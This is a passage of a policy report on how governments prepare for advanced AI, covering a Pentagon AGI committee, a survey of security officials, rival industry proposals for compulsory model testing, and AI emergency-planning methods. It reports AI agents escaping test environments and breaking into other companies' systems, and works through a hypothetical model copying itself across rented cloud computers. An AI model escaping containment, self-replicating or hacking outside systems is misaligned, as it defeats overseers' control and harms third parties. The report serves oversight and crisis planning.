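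Congress also removed the bill's definition of AGI, which covered systems that could potentially equal or surpass human intelligence at most kinds of mental work. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, pointed out that the law uses the term repeatedly without defining it. The committee, like a developer with its own thresholds, can study dangerous systems without first settling what counts as AGI. The phrase "more advanced than any existing" systems also stays current as the technology changes. But Congress would have trouble telling afterwards whether the committee's forecast about AGI had been right.

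The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee, which Congress created to consider AGI, will disband on 31 December 2027 unless Congress renews it. If its members conclude that AGI is likely around 2030, that end date would fall two years or more before AGI is expected.

It is not publicly clear whether the committee has met. If the Pentagon kept to the law, it had held at least two meetings by December 2026. In early March, Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent". Senator Jim Banks had just asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing within 60 days on the department's plans for it. In mid-May, six weeks after the committee's deadline, Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, testified to a House subcommittee. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement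 for the Record*, described AI that had helped US forces strike some 13,000 targets, and a chatbot platform with 1.2 million users. He mentioned neither AGI nor the committee, of which the law makes him a member. This is weak evidence that the committee had not met, since the hearing was about current programmes and the committee may well work in secret, but it suggests that the department's attention was on AI already in use.

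Banks's letter illustrates what a useful assessment would contain. In *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he asks how well the Pentagon can predict Chinese models' capabilities before their release. He also asks whether AI that speeds up AI research could give one side a lasting lead, and whether the United States would notice if China trained an advanced system in a secret data centre. For that last question, he suggests looking at power use, cooling, chip shipments and the layout of buildings. Analysts can investigate questions like these and later check how good their answers were.

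### A survey of national security specialists

A survey from September 2026 suggests that many officials who work on AI are already worried, so getting their attention may not be the main task. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. Nearly half had served in the Defense Department, according to *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

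Most respondents expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032 (63%) or by 2035 (80%). Asked how likely it was that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, 87% put the chance at 10% or more. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, so the median does not reflect a consensus.

The survey's respondents had little confidence that anyone could correct a loss of control. Asked whether operators could detect an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48% said that it depended entirely on implementation and 26% that it would be difficult or impossible. Respondents also said that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a warning sign of lost control.

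Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also stress that, among people who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they themselves considered acceptable. The 61% includes people whose two answers were equal, such as somebody who would accept a 5% risk and estimates it at 5%.

These figures are limited evidence of what "US officials" think. The institute sought people with relevant expertise, and more than 93% of participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. They were also willing to answer more than 70 questions on the subject. An average colonel or diplomat might be less worried, or might never have thought about it. Some respondents had left government and others had never served. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That doesn't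 invalidate the answers, but it is a reason to run a second survey with a different sponsor.

On the other hand, the respondents' level of worry is more striking because the last answers came in six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems.

### The objection that reports take the place of action

A critic could use the survey to argue against the view it seems to support. If the specialists already expect AGI by the early 2030s and think the risk is too high, governments do not lack understanding. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* found almost unanimous agreement among foreign policy experts that governments were failing to keep pace with AI. To such a critic, another assessment would repeat what governments already know, and waiting for it would give ministers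 a respectable reason to delay.

In the foreword to the September survey, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that the national security community has largely reached the right verdict, but that this has not been enough to make its institutions act. They call this "gap between judgment and action" the finding that underlies all the others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the Pentagon has struggled for decades to turn promising prototypes into equipment in use, and they leave open whether the new AI committees will change that.

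The Pentagon's record supports the critic. In 2022 it gave an office the job of overseeing the responsible use of AI, but by February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department did not need a study to know that so many vacancies would limit the office's work. Kraus notes that the department's strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. A department with that outlook could use even an excellent report on AGI mainly as a reason to buy AI faster.

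Supporters of an assessment can reply, with some justification, that specialists agree something is wrong but not on what to do about it. They disagree widely about the chance of losing control and about how much risk to accept. A minister who knows only that many experts are worried cannot decide what to fund or order. Someone has to analyse which ability in which system would call for which response, and what that response would cost. A government that acts on a general sense of alarm might spend billions on a data centre it doesn't need, or restrict a harmless product and discredit the next warning.

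This reply justifies doing the analysis, but not delaying everything else until it is finished. More staff for an understaffed office, exercises for officials and better security at laboratories are worth having under almost any forecast, and a government can start on them while the experts are still writing. The reply also doesn't justify relying on a single report. The European review was out of date within a year of its publication, and an AGI Preparedness Report would age just as quickly. A small permanent team that revises its estimate every few months would serve a government better than one famous author, although the famous author may be needed to persuade heads of government to fund the team.

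Some members of Congress have tried to tie the analysis more closely to action. In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan proposed an amendment to the next defence act that would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the Pentagon (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Its staff would define several tiers of AGI, run war games about crises that such systems might cause, and write response plans covering how the department would work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and the department would have to report every year how many posts it had filled.

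Harrigan's text would also require the staff to identify gaps in the department's legal authorities that could stop it from carrying out its own plans. Neither the European proposal nor section 1535 includes this duty. An assessment of that kind would give ministers a date for AGI and show them whether they could lawfully inspect a model, or order a developer to stop, when they needed to.

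## The view that governments need powers to test and limit frontier models

No US federal law specifically empowers officials to block the release of an AI model they consider too dangerous. Many people who worry about AGI want Congress to create that power before it is needed, and to require developers to submit their models for testing. Since June 2026, the leaders of several companies that such a law would restrain have joined them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said on 8 December that voluntary disclosure was not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

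### Why the law should come first

If five laboratories promise to hold back any model that tests show could help someone make biological weapons, and one releases such a model anyway, it takes customers from the other four and leaves the public about as exposed as if nobody had promised anything. A law would bind all five, whereas a voluntary promise depends on each company keeping it. Companies can foresee being undercut in this way, which is presumably why OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote provisions about competitors into their own policies.

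Smith thinks the industry has built a system that nobody within it controls or feels fully responsible for, Giella (2026) reported in *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*. On 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. The White House Accord calls for outside audits but does not require them.

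Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that if Congress waits for proof of danger before it starts on a law, it may finish several generations of models too late. He points out that models took only four years to go from barely being able to program to writing most of the leading developers' code, and Congress can spend that long on a single law.

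One objection is that a law written early will address the wrong risks. Amodei takes this seriously and used to act on it. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that mainly required developers to disclose what they were doing. In his account, the evidence has since changed. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

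Legislators can avoid part of this dilemma by creating the authority early and leaving the details for later. A quarantine law, for example, can let a port doctor hold a ship without naming the next disease. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes legislation that would authorise increasingly strict measures in advance. Officials could start by demanding information and tests, then require safeguards or set conditions on deployment, and in serious cases restrict a company's access to computing power. The case for these powers doesn't depend on forecasting when AGI will arrive, and powers that officials never need do little harm as long as they can't use them for something else.

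### Four proposals compared

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, is the mildest of the four main proposals. It outlines a federal law that would require developers to submit their most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, before public release. CAISI would examine what each model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

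Amodei's essay followed eight days later. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. According to the company's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would cover a model only if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations and its developer either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. A developer that broke the rules would pay penalties tied to its worldwide revenue, and would pay more for each repeat violation.

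Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks that AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, is probably only a few years away. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokers under federal supervision. The AI industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, laboratories would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

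Microsoft's plan came last, on 8 December, and goes furthest. Constantin (2026) explained in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that the company wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 letting the government halt the release of any frontier model it considers too dangerous.

| | What testers examine | Who tests | What officials could stop | What sets the process off |
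|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk | CAISI before release; certified outside assessors at intervals | Nothing | Plans to release one of the most capable models |
| Anthropic | Biological and cyber risks, loss of control, automated AI research | The developer, with at least one independent evaluator reviewing the work | Deployment, before or after it starts | Training compute plus company size; for a block, a significant risk of catastrophe |
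| Hassabis | Cyber, biological and other high-risk abilities; signs of deception | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | At first nothing; later, US deployment of a model that fails | Scores on benchmarks that the body keeps updating |
| Microsoft | The most consequential risks | The government, on top of company and third-party tests | Release; AI research that is too autonomous; possibly access to compute | Reaching the "true frontier"; rising autonomy, capability and risk |

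The last column matters because the proposals could treat the same model differently. A start-up with 40 employees might train a model with half of Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and find that it is very good at breaking into computers. Anthropic's rules would not apply, because both the model and the company would be too small. Under Hassabis's rules, it would be a frontier model as soon as it reached the required scores. Microsoft would exempt it if the start-up published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because Microsoft wants to spare smaller developers of such models rules they can't meet. Yet publishing the weights is the one kind of release no government could reverse, because copies would soon be on thousands of machines.

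A fixed compute threshold also becomes less strict over time. If algorithms keep improving at the threefold yearly rate that Negele and colleagues reported, in two years a model as capable as today's 10²⁵-operation models would need only about a ninth as much computation, well below the threshold.

The proposals also differ on what happens if testing runs late. OpenAI would set a legal deadline and let the developer release the model without penalty if CAISI missed it, even because of a shortage of staff or hardware. If CAISI were understaffed, many models would be released this way, and a company in a hurry would have little reason to lobby for a bigger CAISI budget. Under the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, the developer would have to wait, so slow testing could keep a harmless and useful model off the market. OpenAI is right to want a deadline, but a missed deadline should not count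 as a pass for a model whose early results look bad. A short extension in such cases would do developers little harm.

These powers cannot work until somebody builds the testing bodies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint, found that most of what the system would need does not exist yet, including threshold definitions and institutions to carry out assessments. Much of that work would fall to policymakers. OpenAI accepts this and would build up CAISI's staff, funding and access to classified computers before making its tests compulsory. That order is sensible, but a law passed in 2027 might not produce its first binding test until much later.

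### Who gains from the rules

The companies asking for these laws are among the richest in the industry, and a sceptic might suspect them of trying to keep competitors out. Testing, security and legal advice cost much the same however many customers a developer has, so a large company can easily afford requirements that may force a small rival to give up.

All four proposals answer this in roughly the same way, by applying only to the most advanced models or the largest developers. This works quite well for Anthropic's version, since a company with half a billion dollars in AI revenue can afford an evaluator. It works less well for Hassabis's, which would cover a small laboratory with an excellent model, though for the same reason his plan would catch the start-up's hacking model. Legislators have to choose between exempting small companies, which protects competition but lets some dangerous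 models through, and regulating by ability, which catches those models at the expense of competition. Governments could ease this trade-off with public money, for instance by paying for the tests of any developer below a certain size.

Large companies might gain more from helping to write the tests than they spend on taking them. Hassabis would have the standards body develop its first evaluations in consultation with the frontier laboratories, and only later build secret tests of its own. He also expects the official title of "Frontier Lab" to carry "significant prestige", and a bank or a ministry might look for that title when choosing a supplier. If the laboratories fund the body, help to write its tests and advertise their results, its independence will need better protection than a few outside experts on the board.

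The sceptic's case is strongest on state laws. OpenAI wants the federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks. If Congress passed OpenAI's version, states could no longer set stricter rules on those risks, and no federal agency would gain the power to stop a release. Anthropic opposes replacing state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. ARI and the other signatories want a federal minimum that states can add to, which is safer while nobody knows how well a federal regulator would do.

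Still, self-interest does not explain everything in these documents. Penalties linked to worldwide revenue would cost Anthropic more than a start-up, and limits on computing power would restrict Microsoft's own data centres. Consumer groups with no model to sell want government powers at least as strong. A rule may be worth having even if it helps an incumbent, but legislators should judge each clause separately.

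### Microsoft's limits on AI that does AI research

Three of the four proposals concentrate their binding powers on deployment. This approach is much better suited to the risk that a model might help a terrorist, who would first need access to it, than to the danger from automated AI research, which starts inside the laboratory before any release.

OpenAI calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, possibly the defining safety issue of the coming decade, and admits that policymakers have no reliable way to measure it. It proposes that developers share measurements with CAISI and that certified assessors periodically check them, along with how each company uses powerful models internally. The government would learn more than it does now, but would need another law to act on what it learned. Hassabis would go a little further, since his standards body could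 coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

Microsoft proposes that governments regulate the research itself by setting "graduated boundaries" for autonomous AI research. Safeguards would become stronger, and limits would eventually apply, as a system's autonomy, capability and risk increased. People could continue to direct research with help from AI. In a hypothetical scheme, a regulator might place no restrictions on a laboratory whose researchers use AI to write code that they then check. It could require outside monitoring once AI agents ran whole experiments overnight, and forbid agents from designing and training each new model while people only read the results. Gradations like these are better than a single line because a laboratory would face the first requirement long before the prohibition, which would give officials time to learn how such research works.

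Constantin reported that Smith also named two things that should be off limits to private companies: AI designed to break encryption, and autonomous recursive self-improvement "with unlimited compute", which Smith describes as AI building ever more capable AI without meaningful human oversight. Read literally, the second ban would stop nobody, because every company's supply of chips is limited. It needs a compute threshold, or at least a method for choosing one. The executive summary of Microsoft's paper takes a more cautious position than Smith's, calling for an evidence-based "conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits.

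Enforcement would be harder than for a ban on release. Everyone can see that a product is on sale, but to find out how much of a company's recent research was done by people, an inspector would need access to its logs, its computing records and probably its staff. Microsoft's proposals to check who is buying computing power on the largest scale, and to keep records that outsiders can verify, would help, though least with a developer that owns its data centres and wants to avoid detection.

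### The danger that governments abuse the power

Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced AI might belong in a national laboratory instead of at a company. That would take decisions about this AI away from firms competing for customers. It could also give one government control of the most capable AI in the country, with no independent company able to match it.

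Lesser powers can also be abused. A president could delay a model because its developer had criticised him, or let officials hint that approval would come sooner if the model gave friendlier answers about the government. An agency might keep a powerful hacking model off the market on safety grounds and then use it to spy. People who fear such abuse can still believe that AI is dangerous, and may oppose giving politicians control over it because they think it is so powerful.

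Under OpenAI's design, the agency can only publish its findings, so it has little to threaten a company with. But a developer could also release a model despite a damning report. Anthropic would instead give the government the power to block models and restrict how it is used. It would limit the rules to four kinds of catastrophic risk, and says its framework contains concrete safeguards against misuse of that power.

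An official who blocks a model should have to name the risk and publish as much of the evidence as is safe. The developer should be able to appeal quickly to a court, and the block should lapse after a month or two unless the official can justify it again. A power to require tests needs fewer safeguards than a power to block models, because a developer that has to hand over a model for testing can still sell it.

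Even without such a law, officials can use software purchases, contracts, export approvals and investigations to put pressure on a company without writing down a reason. A statute with narrow grounds for intervention and a right of appeal would give the company a basis for challenging the government in court. The danger of abuse is therefore a good argument against a vague law, and against putting all frontier computing under state control, but a weak one against having any law.

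### What US law allows now

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, the date on OpenAI's blueprint. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyberattacks and related work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".

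The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model they are working on meets that description. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. These might include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. This is a practical way to give defenders a head start that a test report alone would not provide.

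But the order gives nobody the power to stop a release. It expressly states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. A developer can decline to take part, or release a model on day 31 regardless of the NSA's view. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent advice on making a biological virus would not qualify.

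There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since an attacker could learn from them and a developer could train a model to pass. Keeping the rules secret is harder to defend, because outsiders can't judge whether a voluntary arrangement is working, or whether officials are treating companies fairly, without knowing what the companies have agreed to. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October Democrats were still demanding answers from the administration about a framework it had not published, apparently the one the order required.

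### What the European Union can already do

The European Union has more authority over frontier models than the US government. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the EU market, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

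These powers are closer to Amodei's proposal than anything in American law, and the Commission may soon use them. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

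Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no jurisdiction over these incidents because the agents were being tested, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an agent breaking into somebody else's computers is in the real world, whatever its developer intended. A company could answer that an escape is an accident, not a test.

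If the companies' reading of the exemption is right, the EU can take a model off the market but can do little about what happens in the laboratory beforehand, which is when automated AI research would first become dangerous. European legislators would then have to narrow the exemption. They had a decent reason to include it, since a university group trying out an idea should not need a compliance department. An exemption that ends when a test affects outsiders, or when the developer uses the model for large-scale research, would still protect such a group.

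### What became of the bills in Congress

Several members of Congress proposed similar powers in the summer of 2026. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) to provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models the government considered too dangerous. The companies would have to build the technical means to carry out such orders.

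Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, wanted models tested before release. His July draft (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. It defined a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The definition set no compute threshold, so it would have covered the start-up's hacking model.

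On 29 September, the day of the White House Accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which saves weeks of debate but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing for the bill but expected Congress to stay away until after the elections on 3 November (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

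Nobody counted how many senators supported the bill, so its failure is weak evidence of how much support it had. It also doesn't prove that Cruz opposed giving the government such powers, since he chairs the Commerce Committee and was negotiating his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft from Senate negotiators in mid-September that would create a power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the draft also contained a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

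Those talks stalled too. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz as saying that the two parties did not yet agree and that the committee could take up a bill only after the election, in the last weeks of the old Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was at the White House for the Accord, promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published her own principles, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

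When Smith asked for a law on 8 December, leading members of both parties had drafted versions, but Congress had passed none. Any bill that has not become law expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Warner would have to reintroduce his.

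## The view that governments should plan for AI emergencies

Even a country with an excellent law on frontier models could suffer an AI disaster, because a developer might break the law, testers might miss something, or the model might come from abroad. Supporters of emergency planning therefore want governments to work out their response in advance.

Governments already plan for floods without knowing which river will burst its banks next winter. Flood agencies keep boats, pumps and lists of telephone numbers because almost any flood calls for them. Some of the needs in a severe AI incident are just as predictable. If a model were copying itself across the internet, ministers would have to know which official was in charge, which companies to call and what the law allowed. They would need this information regardless of whether the model counted as AGI or when forecasters had expected it.

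Preparing for one expected disaster can leave a country badly unprepared for a different one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pandemic influenza, which topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for people spreading a virus without having symptoms, as happened with Covid-19. Britain could make a similar mistake with AI, because its National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Expert forecasts about AI differ so widely that nobody can say with confidence whether a catastrophe falls within those limits.

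*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that people who want AI to advance quickly also have a reason to plan for emergencies. Waiting for threats to materialise could end in a catastrophe and a public backlash that holds back AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades. A government that had practised its response could deal with a smaller accident before it caused a panic.

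### Capability-based planning

Mengesha and colleagues want governments to plan for AI emergencies with a method that defence and homeland security planners already use. Planners identify the capabilities a government would need across many different crises, rather than asking which crisis is most likely. A capability here means something a government can do, such as tracing an outbreak, rather than an ability of an AI model.

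Planners first collect a varied set of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues use four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class they ask three either-or questions and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers. For loss of control, they ask whether few or many actors have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has been improving itself. This method keeps planners from choosing only the threats that currently worry them. Of the 15 scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency once used for this purpose, 12 were about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was lopsided.

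Next comes a list of capabilities, each made up of a function and a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, together mean stopping the use of a model that is already in service. Mengesha and colleagues list 65 such pairs. They then judge each pair against each scenario with three yes-or-no tests:

- **Applicable (A):** does the scenario create a need for this?
- **Deployable (D):** could a competent government do it in time without special preparation?
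- **Necessary (N):** would the response fail without it?

Two three-point scales follow, one for effectiveness (E) and one for "externalities" (X), meaning the harm that the measure itself causes.

Last, the government picks a rule for turning the ratings into priorities. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful:

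no-regret score = number of scenarios where A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

A more cautious government could require X = 1, and one worried mainly about the worst cases could count only those. The ratings stay the same under every rule, so a new government with different priorities would not have to redo them.

Mengesha and colleagues mention an unreleased frontier model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Suppose the developer notices after six hours, while one cloud company hosts all the copies, and that by hour 48 they have spread to five companies in three countries. These times and the ratings in the table are invented to show how a planner would use the method to compare two capabilities.

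| | Cutting off the rented computers | Warning allied governments |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scenario call for it? | Yes | Yes |
| When could officials first do it? | Hour 6 | Hour 6 |
| How much would it help? | Greatly at hour 6, only partly by hour 48 | Partly, since allies could look for copies |
| What harm would it do? | Other customers might lose their service | Almost none |
| Would the response fail without it? | Yes, if the developer can't delete the copies | Not while the copies are in one country |
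| Could officials improvise it in time? | No, finding a legal basis would take them three days | Yes, through existing channels |

The planner has found that the government still needs the power to order the cut-off and a phone number for someone at each cloud company who answers at night. Both would also help against a criminal gang running a cyberattack from rented machines, so the same preparation covers two classes of scenario.

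In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues found that a government would have to prepare in advance 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated. The problem was worst for loss of control. When they paired each capability with each loss-of-control scenario, 62% of the pairs involved a capability that the government would need but could not improvise. For cyberattacks the figure was 36%, presumably because many countries already have agencies that deal with them. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that lacked one of them might fail.

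Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule for ranking measures. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. This pattern is plausible, since well-run meetings are useful in almost any crisis but rarely end it.

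These numbers aren't a sound basis for a government budget, because the team rated only a fifth of its list, did the rating itself and gave each capability at most two ratings. The method also doesn't measure what a particular country can already do or set triggers, both of which a complete plan needs. Without triggers, a government can use the method to decide which capabilities to prepare, but not when to use them.

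### From detection to recovery

CNAS wants the US government to build up three capacities: situational awareness, agile policymaking and incident response. To improve situational awareness, it would make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, the lead agency on AI risks, with adequate funding. It would also have Congress protect whistleblowers, and have officials plan how to make tests and information-sharing compulsory if the voluntary arrangements failed.

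Someone then has to report the incident to the government. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and from January 2027 New York will allow 72 hours. But most reporting rules apply only after harm has occurred. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out that California's law counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or damage to property. Although the developer can detect the theft, it usually can't see what the thieves do next.

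Gomez and colleagues would escalate three kinds of event internationally at once, without waiting for evidence of harm: AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. Their precedent is smallpox, since governments must report even a single case to the World Health Organization. Other incidents would qualify if their severity reached Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic") and several countries had to cooperate to contain them. Less serious incidents might lead to an alert or no international response.

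When Gomez and colleagues tested the scheme on ten incidents, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The scheme worked well for a state-sponsored cyberattack, which was a single event with an obvious cause. It had more trouble with sexual deepfakes, which one chatbot produced at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. No single image would alarm a government, so the scheme flagged them only because it groups incidents that have a common cause. The one case the team classed as loss of control led only to an alert, so officials could not rely on severity scores alone to identify the incidents that matter most for AGI.

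The harder decision is how much of a country to switch off. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts incidents into three classes by the response they justify:

- **Class 0** needs nothing beyond measures at a single site, such as one data centre.
- **Class 1** justifies shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network.
- **Class 2** justifies a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electricity, which could endanger billions of people.

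Each step up would need approval from a higher level of government. For Class 2, the most senior politicians would have to decide, based on evidence that left them in very little doubt. Gruetzemacher's test is that the damage from the incident should be roughly as large as the damage from the response. The principle is sensible, but a minister would have to apply it when nobody knew how much damage either would do.

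CNAS recommends regular exercises for government, companies and non-profit groups, and contingency plans that officials could adopt quickly. A working group under the National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the agencies and report to Congress. CNAS explains who should take part more clearly than who could give orders to a company that refused to cooperate.

CNAS wants a formal review after every incident. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by its speed and partly by whether it kept government working and left people free to change course later. By that standard, a country would have recovered badly if it restored electricity but ended up with far fewer people in control.

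### Arrangements in China and Britain

In February 2025 the Chinese government added "artificial intelligence security" incidents to its National Emergency Response Plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. The entry alone is weak evidence of that, but two months later President Xi Jinping also called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

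China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of emergencies into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for early signs of trouble, then contain the damage and rescue people, and finally rebuild. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued a guide that applies these phases to generative AI. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under the guide, companies should prepare before an incident, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when something goes wrong and review their own performance afterwards.

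Chinese officials therefore have a vocabulary for AI emergencies that most governments lack, but the measures behind it are less developed. Zhang and colleagues note that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and the TC260 guide is not binding. They recommend that regulators make developers test for catastrophic risks and adopt threshold policies like those of the American companies. They also suggest setting up direct channels between developers and the authorities, and monitoring computing clusters for models that copy themselves. Most of these proposals belong to the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes, so their proposals offer less to an official already facing an emergency.

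Britain has more expertise and fewer formal arrangements. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said that the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical specialists and was testing the latest models. But he described the government's plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm as "first steps". Officials were developing the plans with the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital department, and he did not say which body would take charge during an incident. The government was also considering how to get companies to report near misses. A taskforce under Lord Vallance, which reports to the prime minister, leads the wider work.

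Two parliamentary committees found fault with Britain's preparations. In November the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, in *Are we ready?* (2026), found that the country's resilience plans were largely out of date because they deal with emergencies one at a time, not with several that set each other off. An AI-assisted attack that took down payments, hospitals and electricity together would be that kind of crisis. Two days later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed ten gaps in the country's AI safety arrangements, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to halt a model's deployment. Whittaker writes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had already warned the government in September 2025 that ministers lacked the powers they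 would need to intervene in a crisis.

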